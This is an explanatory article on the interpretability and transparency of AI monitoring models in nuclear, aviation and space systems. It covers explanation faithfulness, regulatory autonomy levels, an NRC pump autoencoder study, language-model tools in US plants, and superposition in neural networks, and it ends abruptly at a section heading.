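# Interpretability and transparency of large AI models that monitor nuclear plants and aircraft

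## What it means to understand a monitoring model

Nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft have many sensors, which measure temperature, pressure, vibration, electrical current and other quantities. A monitoring system is software that reads those measurements, or related maintenance records, and reports the condition of the equipment. Some monitoring systems do nothing else. Much of this software compares readings with fixed limits or with equations from physics. Engineers now also build it from neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that are tuned on data during training. Some of the newer candidates are large models, which have roughly a billion parameters or more and which developers usually train on broad data before adapting them to a task. Language models are the best-known kind.

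Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out why a model gave a particular output. Transparency is the degree to which the model's internal operation, training data and development records are open to review. Both matter because someone has to decide whether to act on an alarm, and someone else has to decide beforehand whether the plant or airline may use the system. Specialists disagree about how much of either quality these people need and whether a large model can provide it.

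### Detection, diagnosis and prognosis

The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2013 report *Advanced Surveillance, Diagnostic and Prognostic Techniques in Monitoring Structures, Systems and Components* describes monitoring as a chain of tasks. Detection, which the agency calls surveillance, finds that equipment or a measured quantity such as flow has departed from its normal state. Diagnosis identifies the fault, such as a worn bearing rather than a blocked inlet. Prognosis estimates how long the part has until it fails, ideally as a spread of probabilities for that one item, based on its past use, its sensor history and the failures of similar parts. Diagnosis should come before prognosis because different faults progress to failure in different ways, so a forecast made without a diagnosis may rest on the wrong model of decay.

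Anomaly detection, diagnosis and prognosis each call for a different kind of explanation. An anomaly detector learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when new data depart from it. It can correctly detect that a pump is running oddly without having any information about the cause, so a list of the abnormal readings is about the most it can be expected to provide. An engineer who receives a diagnosis wants to know why it is this fault and not another with the same symptoms. A prognosis is harder to check, because an engineer who trusts the forecast replaces the part before it can fail. *A Survey of Health Management User Objectives in Aerospace Systems* (Wheeler, Kurtoglu and Poll, 2010) lists this among the costs of prognosis, since crews may replace parts that were in no danger of failing and engineers then have to examine the removed units to set better thresholds.

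### Four meanings of "understandable"

People who ask for an understandable model may want any of four things, and a model can provide one without the others.

Engineers may want to understand a single decision, such as why an alarm sounded at ten past three. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta and Frost, 2022) illustrates this with a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of questions about the input. A person can understand all of a small tree, and therefore every prediction it will make, which is a global explanation. If a tree is too large for that but not too deep, a person can still follow the path that one case took from the first question to the answer, which is a local explanation. Methods for explaining opaque models usually give local explanations, so an engineer who has read a hundred of them knows something about those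 cases and very similar ones, but perhaps very little about the next unusual case.

Reviewers may want to examine how the model works inside, but access to its parameters is not enough. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a language model whose 671 billion parameters anyone can read without learning why the model did what it did. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers still have to treat large language models largely as black boxes, systems whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not.

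A reviewer can also examine a model's data and development record without looking inside the network. This review covers which sensors supplied the data and over which years, which faults the data include and who labelled them, and what the developers changed after a failed test. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives weight to this kind of evidence. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) holds that a machine-learning model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it.

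Finally, they may want to trace each function to a written requirement. In conventional safety software, an engineer can start from a requirement such as "close the valve when pressure exceeds this limit" and find the code that implements it and the test that checks it. The engineer can also look for code that serves no requirement. A trained network has no such lines of code. EASA accepts that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. Disclosing all the parameters and data would not narrow this gap.

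### How an explanation can be clear and wrong

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model actually computed. Faithfulness is usually contrasted with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that an explanation can have either one without the other.

A monitoring model's explanation can be right about the equipment but wrong about why the model raised an alarm. Suppose a neural network, trained on records of past failures, monitors a pump that draws cooling water from a river. In July it raises an alarm with the explanation that vibration at the motor-side bearing has risen from 2 to 5 millimetres per second, which suggests wear. A technician opens the pump and finds a worn bearing. The explanation is clear and matches what a pump engineer would expect, but the network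 gave vibration hardly any weight. It relied on the river's temperature, because nearly all the bearing failures in the training records happened in summer. When the new bearing wears out in January, vibration again reaches 5 millimetres per second, but the network raises no alarm because the river is at 6 degrees.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached its conclusion in a different way. The technician's inspection did not test faithfulness, because it compared the explanation with the pump rather than with the model's reasoning.

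Such a text can arise without bad intent. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component writes the explanation, having learned from explanations that people wrote. Such a component would learn what engineers usually write about bearing alarms, and nothing in its training would tie its explanations to the river. Their own example is a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending and the reasons attached to it. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. The pump example supports their argument, because the faithful explanation, "The river is warm", would have struck the technician as absurd, and somebody might then have retrained the model before winter.

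*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical test for measuring faithfulness. An observer predicts what the model will do on a slightly altered input, once after seeing only the model's answer and once after seeing the answer with its explanation. A faithful explanation should make the predictions better. In the pump example, a reader of the July text would predict that the alarm clears if vibration falls back to 2 while the river stays warm. The alarm would stay on, so the explanation would have made the prediction worse.

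But the result depends heavily on which alterations the tester picks. If they all came from summer records, in which warm water and heavy vibration occur together, the false explanation might pass. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, describes the same difficulty across the field, where measuring faithfulness remains an open problem. According to the thesis, researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use stand-in measures that rest on different assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model.

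### Who needs the explanation, and when

Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reports that EASA lists flight crews, air traffic controllers, maintainers, developers, certification authorities and safety investigators as users of explanations in aviation. Wheeler and colleagues suspect that health monitoring spread slowly through aerospace partly because what engineers build differs from what such groups want. Most of these users fall into four audiences, which differ mainly in how much time they have.

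An operator in a control room or cockpit may have only seconds to interpret an alarm. That is enough for most systems in a nuclear plant, because operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their panels and check a doubtful reading against another instrument. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) contrast these systems with black-box models in their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They expect a black-box model to cause two opposite problems. Operators may second-guess everything it produces, or they may stop checking it because it is usually right. In a few seconds, an operator can probably absorb only a short explanation, such as which readings drove the alarm and whether the model has encountered similar conditions before. Flehmig and colleagues complain that experts tend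 to design explanation methods for other experts, and such methods are little help to an operator at a console.

A maintenance engineer has days to pull the pump's history, compare it with a sister pump and open the casing. The engineer most wants to know the type and location of the fault, since this reduces the test equipment needed and shortens the repair. The engineer is also well placed to catch an unfaithful explanation, but only over many alarms and missed faults, because a single inspection, like the one in July, can easily mislead.

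The licensing reviewer works before the system enters service, when there is no alarm to explain, and needs to know how the model behaves across its whole operational domain, the stated range of conditions in which people may use it. Explanations of single decisions only sample that behavior, so the development record and the link to requirements matter more to the reviewer. A reviewer who asked for the dates of the pump failures would have found the fault in the model without reading any explanations.

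An accident investigator is the last to need an explanation and has months to study it. The investigator needs the recorded inputs and the exact version of the model that was running, which may no longer exist if someone has since updated the model. It matters most that the explanation is faithful to what the model computed, because a plausible but wrong one can end an inquiry too early. EASA's 2024 concept paper also separates explanations by when they are used, with one chapter on those for development and after operations and another on those during operation.

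### Defence in depth, safety-related equipment and the safety case

Nuclear and aviation engineers try not to let safety hang on one component, and they have settled terms for how they go about it.

Defence in depth is the use of several independent barriers, so that one failure does not cause an accident. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect the principle to apply to AI as well, so that safety does not depend on any single layer, however robust. If the pump model misses a fault, a low-flow alarm and a standby pump should still protect the plant. This works only if the barriers are independent. Two monitoring systems that read the same sensor count as one barrier, because a fault in that sensor can make both fail.

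American nuclear regulators class equipment as safety-related if it must work to prevent or limit an accident. Emergency cooling pumps are in this class, while the office software that schedules their maintenance generally is not. The class largely determines how much proof a regulator wants.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One of its claims might be that the reactor will still be cooled if the model misses a bearing fault, with the standby pump's test record as evidence. An account of how the model works can also serve as evidence, but the case can rest mostly on the barriers around the model. Much of the dispute over interpretability is about how far it should rest on those barriers.

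### From advice to automatic action

How well people need to understand a monitoring model depends heavily on what it is allowed to do. Regulators rank the possibilities on a scale. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, published one in its 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, and EASA has another for aviation, but the two match only roughly.

| Who decides and acts | US nuclear level | European aviation level |
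|---|---|---|
| No AI in use | 0 | none |
| AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | no separate level | 0 |
| AI informs or advises; a person decides and acts | 1 if plant safety and control are unaffected, 2 if they could be affected | 1 |
| AI decides and acts; a person supervises | 3 | 2 |
| AI acts with little or no human involvement | 4 | 3 |

The same level number can mean different things in the two industries. At Level 2 in the nuclear plan, a person vets and carries out every recommendation, while at Level 2 in aviation the system may act by itself under supervision. EASA (2026) published draft guidance in June that extends to the highest level of its scale, where the human user may be remote or absent.

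A reactor protection system automatically shuts the reactor down when a reading crosses a limit, and few people find that troubling, because engineers chose the limit and specified the response. The NRC plan reserves the word "autonomy" for systems that have learned from data both when to act and what to do. The need for understanding rises with the level of autonomy because learned behaviour replaces a person's judgement and there is less time to catch a mistake. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish cases by whether people can verify an output before anything acts on it. If they can, a robust check may make up for an opaque model. Otherwise, either the model has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failure. An explanation to the operator is then of little use, so any understanding has to come earlier, from the reviewer.

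Systems with little autonomy can also cause harm. The same three regulators describe a hypothetical AI system that studies maintenance data from a reactor's turbine and recommends skipping some of the work. Although the system controls nothing, less maintenance could lead to more false turbine trips, each of which may shut down the reactor and place an unnecessary demand on its safety systems. The regulators therefore rate a system on both its autonomy and the significance of its failure, and a system that only gives advice can still rate high on the second scale.

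There are four competing views on what justifies trusting a monitoring model. The first is that engineers should use a model that is interpretable by construction, meaning that its calculation is simple enough, or close enough to the physics, for them to follow. The second is that they can use an opaque model and rely on a separate method to explain each output after the fact. The third is that they should use mechanistic interpretability, which involves looking for the internal parts of a network that produce a behaviour and changing those parts to test whether they do. The fourth is that they should rely instead on extensive testing and on independent safeguards that keep the plant or aircraft safe when the model is wrong, whether or not anyone can explain the error.

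## Monitoring models in reactors, aircraft and spacecraft

US federal rules require nuclear plant operators to monitor specified equipment and to do the related tests and maintenance at least once per refuelling cycle or every 24 months, whichever is shorter. Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring* that crews therefore do much of this work at fixed intervals, regardless of the state of the part, and that some of it is labour-intensive. A model that read the sensors continuously could show crews which pumps need attention.

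In its report for the NRC, the team led by Idaho National Laboratory tries this on a reactor coolant pump. A small neural network uses 53 simulated readings to estimate how fast water is leaking through the pump's thermal barrier, and the team then applies explanation tools to the estimates. Two months later, NRC staff published a simpler pump monitor and described nearly every step of building it, so it makes a good worked example.

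### How an autoencoder monitors a pump

In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) studied what such software can and cannot do, using the recirculation pumps that drive water through the core of a boiling water reactor. They ran a simulator built for training reactor operators at full power for about four hours and recorded data every second, which gave 14,878 time steps. From the 46 recorded quantities, they used expert judgement to pick seven: the reactor's power, and the flow, upper seal pressure and lower seal pressure of each of two pumps.

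The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input, in this case readings from normal operation only. An encoder compresses the readings into a smaller set of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the readings from that set. The smaller set cannot hold an exact copy, so training favours regularities that let the network rebuild the readings from less information. In the simulator, for instance, reactor power follows pump flow, and a network that has captured this relation can store one number and recover both readings from it. If flow and power later stop moving together, the rebuilt readings will not match the actual ones, even if each actual reading is still within its normal limits.

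Villarreal and colleagues fed their network overlapping windows of data, each starting one second after the last, and tried lengths of 10, 15 and 20 seconds. Windows let the network learn how readings change over time as well as how they relate to each other. The network has four layers of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which process a sequence step by step and carry some information forward. The layers have 128, 64, 64 and 128 units, sizes the team chose arbitrarily as a starting point.

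These sizes determine the number of parameters. An LSTM layer with n units and m inputs has 4n(m + n + 1) parameters, so the first layer, which has seven inputs, has 69,632. The other three layers and the output bring the total to 251,783. A large model has at least about four thousand times as many, but a reader would learn little about what the detector does even from its smaller set of parameters.

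To find anomalies, a program measures how far each reconstruction is from the actual readings, using the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/N) × Σ (Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ)²

Here Xᵢ is an actual value, X̂ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of it, and N is the number of values compared. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling out and gives large errors extra weight. After squaring, errors of 2 and 2 average 4, while errors of 0 and 4 average 8. Squaring can also make errors in a quantity measured in thousands far outweigh those in one measured in hundreds, so engineers may need to put all readings on a common scale first.

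An alarm also needs a threshold. On the four hours of normal data, the error averaged 0.618, with a standard deviation of 0.0605. The team first set the threshold at the highest error in those data, but the detector was too sensitive and could flag normal running as a fault, evidently because four hours had not covered the full range of normal variation. The team then doubled the threshold, which put it at least ten standard deviations above the average error.

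With the threshold doubled, the system may detect a mild fault late or miss it, because small faults produce small errors. In one test, the team introduced and removed a seal failure several times at increasing severity, and the milder versions changed the error less. An alarm also gives an operator little information. It shows only that one number, summed over all seven readings, crossed a threshold that was raised because a lower one caused false alarms.

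### Twenty-seven faults found and one missed

The error does not identify the fault, so Villarreal and colleagues trained a separate network for diagnosis. It learned from labelled 60-second simulations of six faults: a runaway, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure in each of the two pumps. The team simulated each fault at 500 severities, from 0.1 to 50 percent, and held back some of the 3,000 runs for testing.

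This classifier computes a score z for each fault and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of fault i = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The fault with the highest probability becomes the diagnosis. The six probabilities always add up to one, and "no fault" is not among the options, so the classifier will diagnose a fault even when the pump is healthy. The classifier is therefore usable only after the autoencoder has raised an alarm.

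The team tested the two networks together on 27 simulated hours of operation, with faults that began between 10 and 30 minutes in. The networks detected and correctly classified all 27 faults. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average, with a 5th percentile of 2.1 seconds and a 95th percentile of 42.5 seconds. With 27 runs, the 95th percentile depends on the slowest one or two.

The team then added a seventh fault, a leak in a heat exchanger tube. The autoencoder could not distinguish the leak from normal operation. The team also trained a new classifier to recognise all seven faults from the same seven readings, and it performed worse than the original, even on the six faults that the original had handled well. Villarreal and colleagues attribute this to the choice of inputs, since the leak apparently had too little effect on the power, flow and seal pressures.

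Explaining the network's outputs would not have exposed this failure, because there was no alarm to explain and the network had computed its error correctly from readings that looked normal. A reviewer could have found the gap without examining the network, by listing the faults the equipment can suffer and asking which of the seven readings each one would change.

The simulator also made the task easier than it would be in a plant. Its data were clean and regular, and every fault reached full severity instantly, whereas a real seal may wear slowly. The autoencoder was trained only on full-power operation, so it might raise a false alarm during the normal decline in a reactor's power before refuelling. Villarreal and colleagues say they do not know how either network would perform on real plant data. Their monitor is a research exercise with a hypothetical use, in which it would only give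 advice.

*Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) extends the same kind of model with attention, a mechanism that weights some parts of the input more than others, to detect several anomalies and locate them in time. An operator would find this more useful than a single error score, provided the weights actually indicate what drove the alarm.

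Some AI monitoring has reached working plants. The consultancy Verdantix reports in *Nuclear's comeback needs a two-way power exchange with AI* that AI tools at Constellation's Limerick plant in Pennsylvania flagged wrongly calibrated sensors before they could trigger costly reductions in power, and that Constellation is extending the pilot to its other plants. One success reported by a consultancy is thin evidence of reliability, although it does come from sensors in a working reactor.

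### Jet engines and satellites

Much aerospace research concerns prognosis, and a lot of it uses one dataset of simulated jet engines. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues at NASA described the simulation in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (2008). Each engine starts with a little wear, develops a fault and deteriorates until it fails. The dataset contains 21 sensor readings and three operating settings for every flight. For the test engines, the record stops before failure, and a model has to predict how many flights are left.

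The usual scoring rule penalises late predictions more than early ones. If d is the predicted number of remaining flights minus the true number, the penalty is e^(−d/13) − 1 for an early prediction and e^(d/10) − 1 for a late one. Predicting failure 20 flights too early therefore adds about 3.7 penalty points, and predicting it 20 flights too late adds about 6.4. The rule quantifies how many good parts engineers would replace to avoid one failure in service, a judgement they would otherwise leave unstated.

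Results depend heavily on how varied the flights are. In 2018 Li, Ding and Sun reported a typical error of about 12.6 flights for a neural network on the easiest data set, which has one flight condition and one type of fault. On the hardest, with six conditions and two types of fault, the error was about 23.3 flights. Later networks have lowered both figures. But researchers commonly cap the remaining life to be predicted at around 125 flights, because a healthy engine shows too little wear to indicate how long it will last. The published errors therefore mostly describe the last part of an engine's life. The engines are also simulated, and a good score on them doesn't show that an airline has used the model.

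Satellites are a better source of real data, since they send measurements to the ground throughout their lives. Kotowski and colleagues built the *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) from real mission records in which engineers had labelled the anomalies. The engineers also labelled rare but normal events, such as unusual planned operations, which an anomaly detector can easily mistake for faults.

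The benchmark penalises false alarms heavily and checks whether an algorithm identifies when the anomaly occurred and which subsystem and measurements it affected. Identifying the subsystem and measurements is a modest explanation, but it suits a ground controller who has to decide which specialist to call. In the 2024 tests, the usual algorithms did not meet the operators' needs. Like the turbofan data, the benchmark is a research tool. Models that do well on it would advise ground staff, not command the spacecraft.

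### What language models do in American plants

None of the models described so far needs to be large. The nuclear industry has adopted large models quickly, but mostly for work other than monitoring. An *IEEE Spectrum* article of October 2026, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reports that nearly all of the 94 American reactors have had the chance to adopt AI in 2026 and that most have done so. One supplier, Nuclearn, reports more than 65 American partners. According to the article, the language-model assistants give their output to people and are not used in plant operations.

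The most widely available assistant is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, from the Californian company Atomic Canyon. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes its two tools, which became available in August after a six-month pilot. One answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports. The other finds past plant events similar to a problem an engineer describes, even if the wording differs. The search relies on models that Atomic Canyon trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents.

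An engineer may be able to use NIVA to find out how other plants dealt with bearing failures, but not whether a bearing at their own plant is failing. Its answers are easier to check than a monitoring alarm because the engineer can read the source document. Checking still matters. In *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a presentation from the research institute that managed the project, Austin (2026) warns that all the screenshots show unverified output.

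A third NIVA tool would come closer to monitoring, though it would be used only after a person or another system had noticed a problem. Austin describes it as producing plans for degraded components or abnormal system conditions, and in March scheduled it for the second quarter of 2026. In August, World Nuclear News reported that it was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year.

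Diablo Canyon in California installed an earlier Atomic Canyon product in 2024. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reports that staff there spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, which explains the product's appeal. It also reports that Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, firmly rejected the idea of AI running a nuclear plant at present.

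Southern Nuclear has gone a little further. Burkett (2025), in *AI at work*, describes AI agents that employees built with Microsoft's Copilot, including one that helps managers review measures of plant performance. That agent nearly meets the definition of a monitoring system, although helping managers with a review is very different from raising an alarm. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn is also working with GSE Solutions to put AI into the simulators that train operators. The AI in these simulators cannot affect a real reactor.

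### Language models that read sensor data

In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) at Hitachi also gave language models the pump monitor's task of detecting and classifying faults in industrial sensor data. The models did best with summary statistics instead of raw readings, and several models with specialised prompts were more sensitive to faults than a single model. But someone has to choose the statistics, and the chosen statistics could miss a fault that changes the rhythm of a vibration without changing its average or spread, much as the seven pump readings missed the tube leak.

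Lee and colleagues describe the models' written reasoning as inherently explainable, which seems too generous because that reasoning may not reflect how the models reach their predictions. They also found that the models often calibrated their predictions poorly when faults recurred, which would be a serious weakness in monitoring equipment that runs for decades.

In *Vision-Driven Fault Detection and Diagnostic in Nuclear Power Plants*, Tonday Rodriguez, Saderkeen and colleagues used a program that draws a graph of each selected sensor reading from a simulated reactor. A model with seven billion parameters, trained on images and text, describes the graphs in words. The program then removes filler words and passes the text to a much smaller language model, which assigns it to one of 14 classes. The team compared several classifiers with a conventional LSTM network trained on the numerical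 data.

| Classifier | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional LSTM | not given | 94.7% |
| BERT | 110 million | 92.8% |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 88.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 84.6% |

The paper concludes that the number of parameters does not noticeably affect accuracy, but Llama-3-8B was eight points less accurate than a model about a seventieth of its size. The conventional network, which uses no language, was the most accurate.

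The language models add a description that an operator can read. The classifier works from that description, so the text is part of the computation, unlike an explanation written after the decision. An operator can see from it that pressure fell and temperature rose, but not why the classifier chose one fault over another. The team compared the descriptions by coherence and length, and a false description can score well on both.

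*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connects GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to a physical laboratory loop that imitates part of a reactor. The model compares live temperature, pressure, flow and electrical readings with predictions from a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real loop, and writes advice for the operator. Because the digital twin supplies the expected values, the language model mainly interprets the differences, and a simple threshold on each difference could probably do some of this. The researchers left a small amount of randomness in the model's responses, so the same readings could produce different advice on another occasion, which an accident investigator would need to know.

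Newer models have surpassed the ones used in these experiments, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models could do. The experiments' designs still show where a language model would get its information and what someone would have to check.

A language model can also forecast readings without writing anything for the operator. Hefei Institutes of Physical Science (2026) describes NPP-GPT, a pretrained language model adapted to predict several plant measurements at once. In tests on six sets of operating conditions, it beat several standard forecasting methods and handled noise and missing data well. A program can detect anomalies by comparing such forecasts with later readings, just as the pump monitor compares readings with their reconstructions. But the model outputs only numbers, so it gives the operator no more of an explanation than the autoencoder does.

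### Plans for large models that act

Several projects, all at an early stage, would give a model some control over a reactor. Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) describes AROMA-GPT, a language-model agent meant to supervise and control advanced reactors. The same group has built a tool that searches NRC documents, and one of its researchers says the team always wants a person to verify that tool's results. Verification is straightforward for a passage from a regulation but would be harder for a control action that has to take effect within seconds.

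*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) proposes a model trained specifically for reactor control. The researchers generated the training data with reactor simulators and tested the model in a closed loop, where its actions change the simulated reactor and therefore the next readings it receives. This is a stricter test than classifying recorded faults because errors can build up, but it did not involve a physical reactor. Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker NVIDIA intend to go further with PROMETHEUS, which POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) describes as a demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI.

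The Chinese state-owned company CGN has put AI models into the control system of Hualong One 2.0, a reactor design it has only just unveiled. According to company figures reported by Nuclear Engineering International, the system is supposed to cut daily manual operations by 30 percent and general maintenance work by half.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences has a broader AI plan for ADANES, a type of nuclear plant in which a particle accelerator fires protons at a target to release the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Institute of Modern Physics (2026) divides the plan into five layers: shared data, models based on physics, control of physical equipment, coordination among AI agents, and continuous evolution. He Yuan, the project's technical director, says that combining data, physics and expert knowledge should reconcile opaque AI with the industry's strict safety requirements.

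The intended uses include both monitoring and control. *加速器驱动先进核能系统智能解决方案发布* (第一财经 [Yicai], 2026) lists fast simulation, intelligent control to keep the accelerator beam stable, early warning of faults, and digital assessment of nuclear safety. No full plant exists yet to test them on. *给核燃料发掘“新矿藏”，让核废料重新发电* (叶 [Ye] and 刁 [Diao], 2026) reports that the facility meant to prove the engineering is still under construction, and that its builders expect to finish it in 2028. In this design, the chain reaction stops whenever the beam does, a safeguard that does not require anyone to understand the AI.

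The nuclear systems differ most in what they read and in whether anyone uses them yet:

| System | Main input | Status | Advises or acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC pump monitor | simulated sensor data | research | would advise |
| Limerick sensor checks | plant data | pilot, being extended | advises |
| NIVA search tools, Nuclearn | documents and records | deployed | advise |
| NIVA troubleshooting tool | reported equipment problems | in development | would advise |
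| Southern Nuclear's agents | plant records | deployed | advise |
| Hitachi and graph-reading classifiers | industrial or simulated sensor data | research | would advise |
| GPT-4o on a test loop | live laboratory readings | laboratory test | advises |
| NPP-GPT | plant measurements | research | would advise |
| AROMA-GPT | reactor data | proposed | would act |
| Foundation model for reactor control | simulated reactor data | research | acts in a simulator |
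| PROMETHEUS | reactor data | planned demonstration | would act |
| Hualong One 2.0 control system | plant data | new design | would automate some operations |
| ADANES road map | plant data and physics models | proposed | would do both |

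## Why large models are harder to understand than small ones

Engineers have tried models for reactor monitoring that range from about 250,000 parameters to many billions. Larger models are generally harder to understand, but size is only one reason. A large language model also spreads its computation across shared parts, learns its behaviour from broad training data instead of a list of requirements, and often comes from a supplier who keeps its details private. Small models can have these problems too, and researchers have recently found some large models that are easier to understand than smaller ones.

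### Too many numbers to check

The simplest alarm for the NRC's simulated pumps would compare each of the seven readings with a fixed limit, and an engineer could check every limit against the pump's design documents. The autoencoder that NRC staff trained on the same readings has 251,783 parameters. The table shows how long a person would take to look at every number once, at one second each without a break.

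| Monitor or model | Numbers to check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm with seven thresholds | 7 | 7 seconds |
| Pump autoencoder | 251,783 | about 3 days |
| Language model with a billion parameters | 1 billion | about 32 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | about 21,000 years |

These times understate the difficulty, because the effect of one parameter in a network depends on the others, whereas a pressure limit makes sense on its own. Even the autoencoder has about 32 billion pairs of parameters, and checking those would take a thousand years. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) contrasts language models with linear regression and decision trees, whose outputs are easy to relate to their structure and training data. The autoencoder's outputs are also hard to relate to its structure and training data, although it is thousands of times smaller than most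 language models.

An engineer can still explore the autoencoder from outside, for instance by lowering one seal pressure in steps, holding the other readings steady and plotting the error. Pressures have a natural order, and small changes in them usually have small effects. Text has no such order, and adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs.

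Gan and colleagues add that some behaviours appear only in large models, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. A developer who studies a small version first may therefore never see them.

### Shared neurons and overlapping features

Each neuron in a network outputs a number, called its activation, that rises for some inputs and falls for others. A feature is a recognisable property of the input, such as a leaking seal. In large language models, many neurons respond to several unrelated features and few seem to match just one, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). This makes the models much harder to understand, because a reviewer can't tell from such a neuron's activation which feature is present.

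One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of activations, and these directions overlap.

Suppose a network has only two neurons to represent five pump faults. We can draw each fault as an arrow of length 1, with the first neuron's activation plotted across the page and the second's up the page. At most two arrows can be at right angles to each other, so the network spaces all five evenly, 72 degrees apart. To score a fault, the next layer multiplies each neuron's current activation by the matching coordinate of that fault's arrow and adds the two results.

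| Fault | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score with bearing wear only | Score with bearing wear and a blocked inlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing wear | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Seal leak | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Blocked inlet | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Sensor drift | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Overheating | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The neuron 1 column shows why a single neuron is hard to interpret. Its activation rises with bearing wear, a seal leak or overheating, so an engineer who watched only that neuron could not tell which of the three faults had occurred.

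When a worn bearing is the only fault, seal leak and overheating still score 0.31 each. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. The network can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every score and setting negative results to zero, which leaves only bearing wear, at 0.69. But if the inlet is also blocked, the two arrows add up to a shorter one that points exactly in the seal-leak direction. After the same correction, seal leak has a weak positive score although there is no leak, and both real faults score zero.

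Superposition works well only if features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, and at 90 percent it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

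*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for sharing space, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others. Serious equipment faults are both rare and safety-critical. Training usually reduces the average error, so the model may represent these faults with overlapping directions unless the developers give them extra weight. An earthquake or a loss of power can also cause several faults at once, which is when overlapping directions work worst.

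Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe superposition as still a hypothesis in real language models, because neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons. They cite Lecomte and colleagues, who showed that this can happen even in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

The best evidence in favour comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), a study of four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The study treated each token as a feature and measured how much the tokens' directions overlap in the final layer. The average squared overlap was roughly inversely proportional to the model's width, the number of activations that pass from one layer to the next. The typical overlap is thus about 0.03 at a width of 1,024 and 0.016 at 4,096.

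By this measure, a wider model has less interference between any two features. The number of features can reach about half the square of the width, or some 8 million at a width of 4,096, before some have to overlap more. The measurement covers only tokens, which outnumber the dimensions of the final layer and so have to share them. It is much weaker evidence of how a model stores an idea such as a worn seal.

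A known flaw is also hard to remove when a model spreads its computation across many neurons. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) found that a skin-cancer classifier relied partly on plasters, rulers and reddened skin in the photographs. From one layer of 512 neurons, they deleted 40 that responded to these features. A red tint still cut the classifier's accuracy on samples without melanoma by more than 20 percent, so other neurons evidently carried the same information. Only retraining on altered photographs greatly reduced the problem.

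Tracing a model's computation forwards is also hard. Barez and colleagues report that most current methods explain one output token at a time and struggle with behaviour that spans many tokens. A one-page diagnosis could need hundreds of separate analyses.

### No list of requirements behind the behaviour

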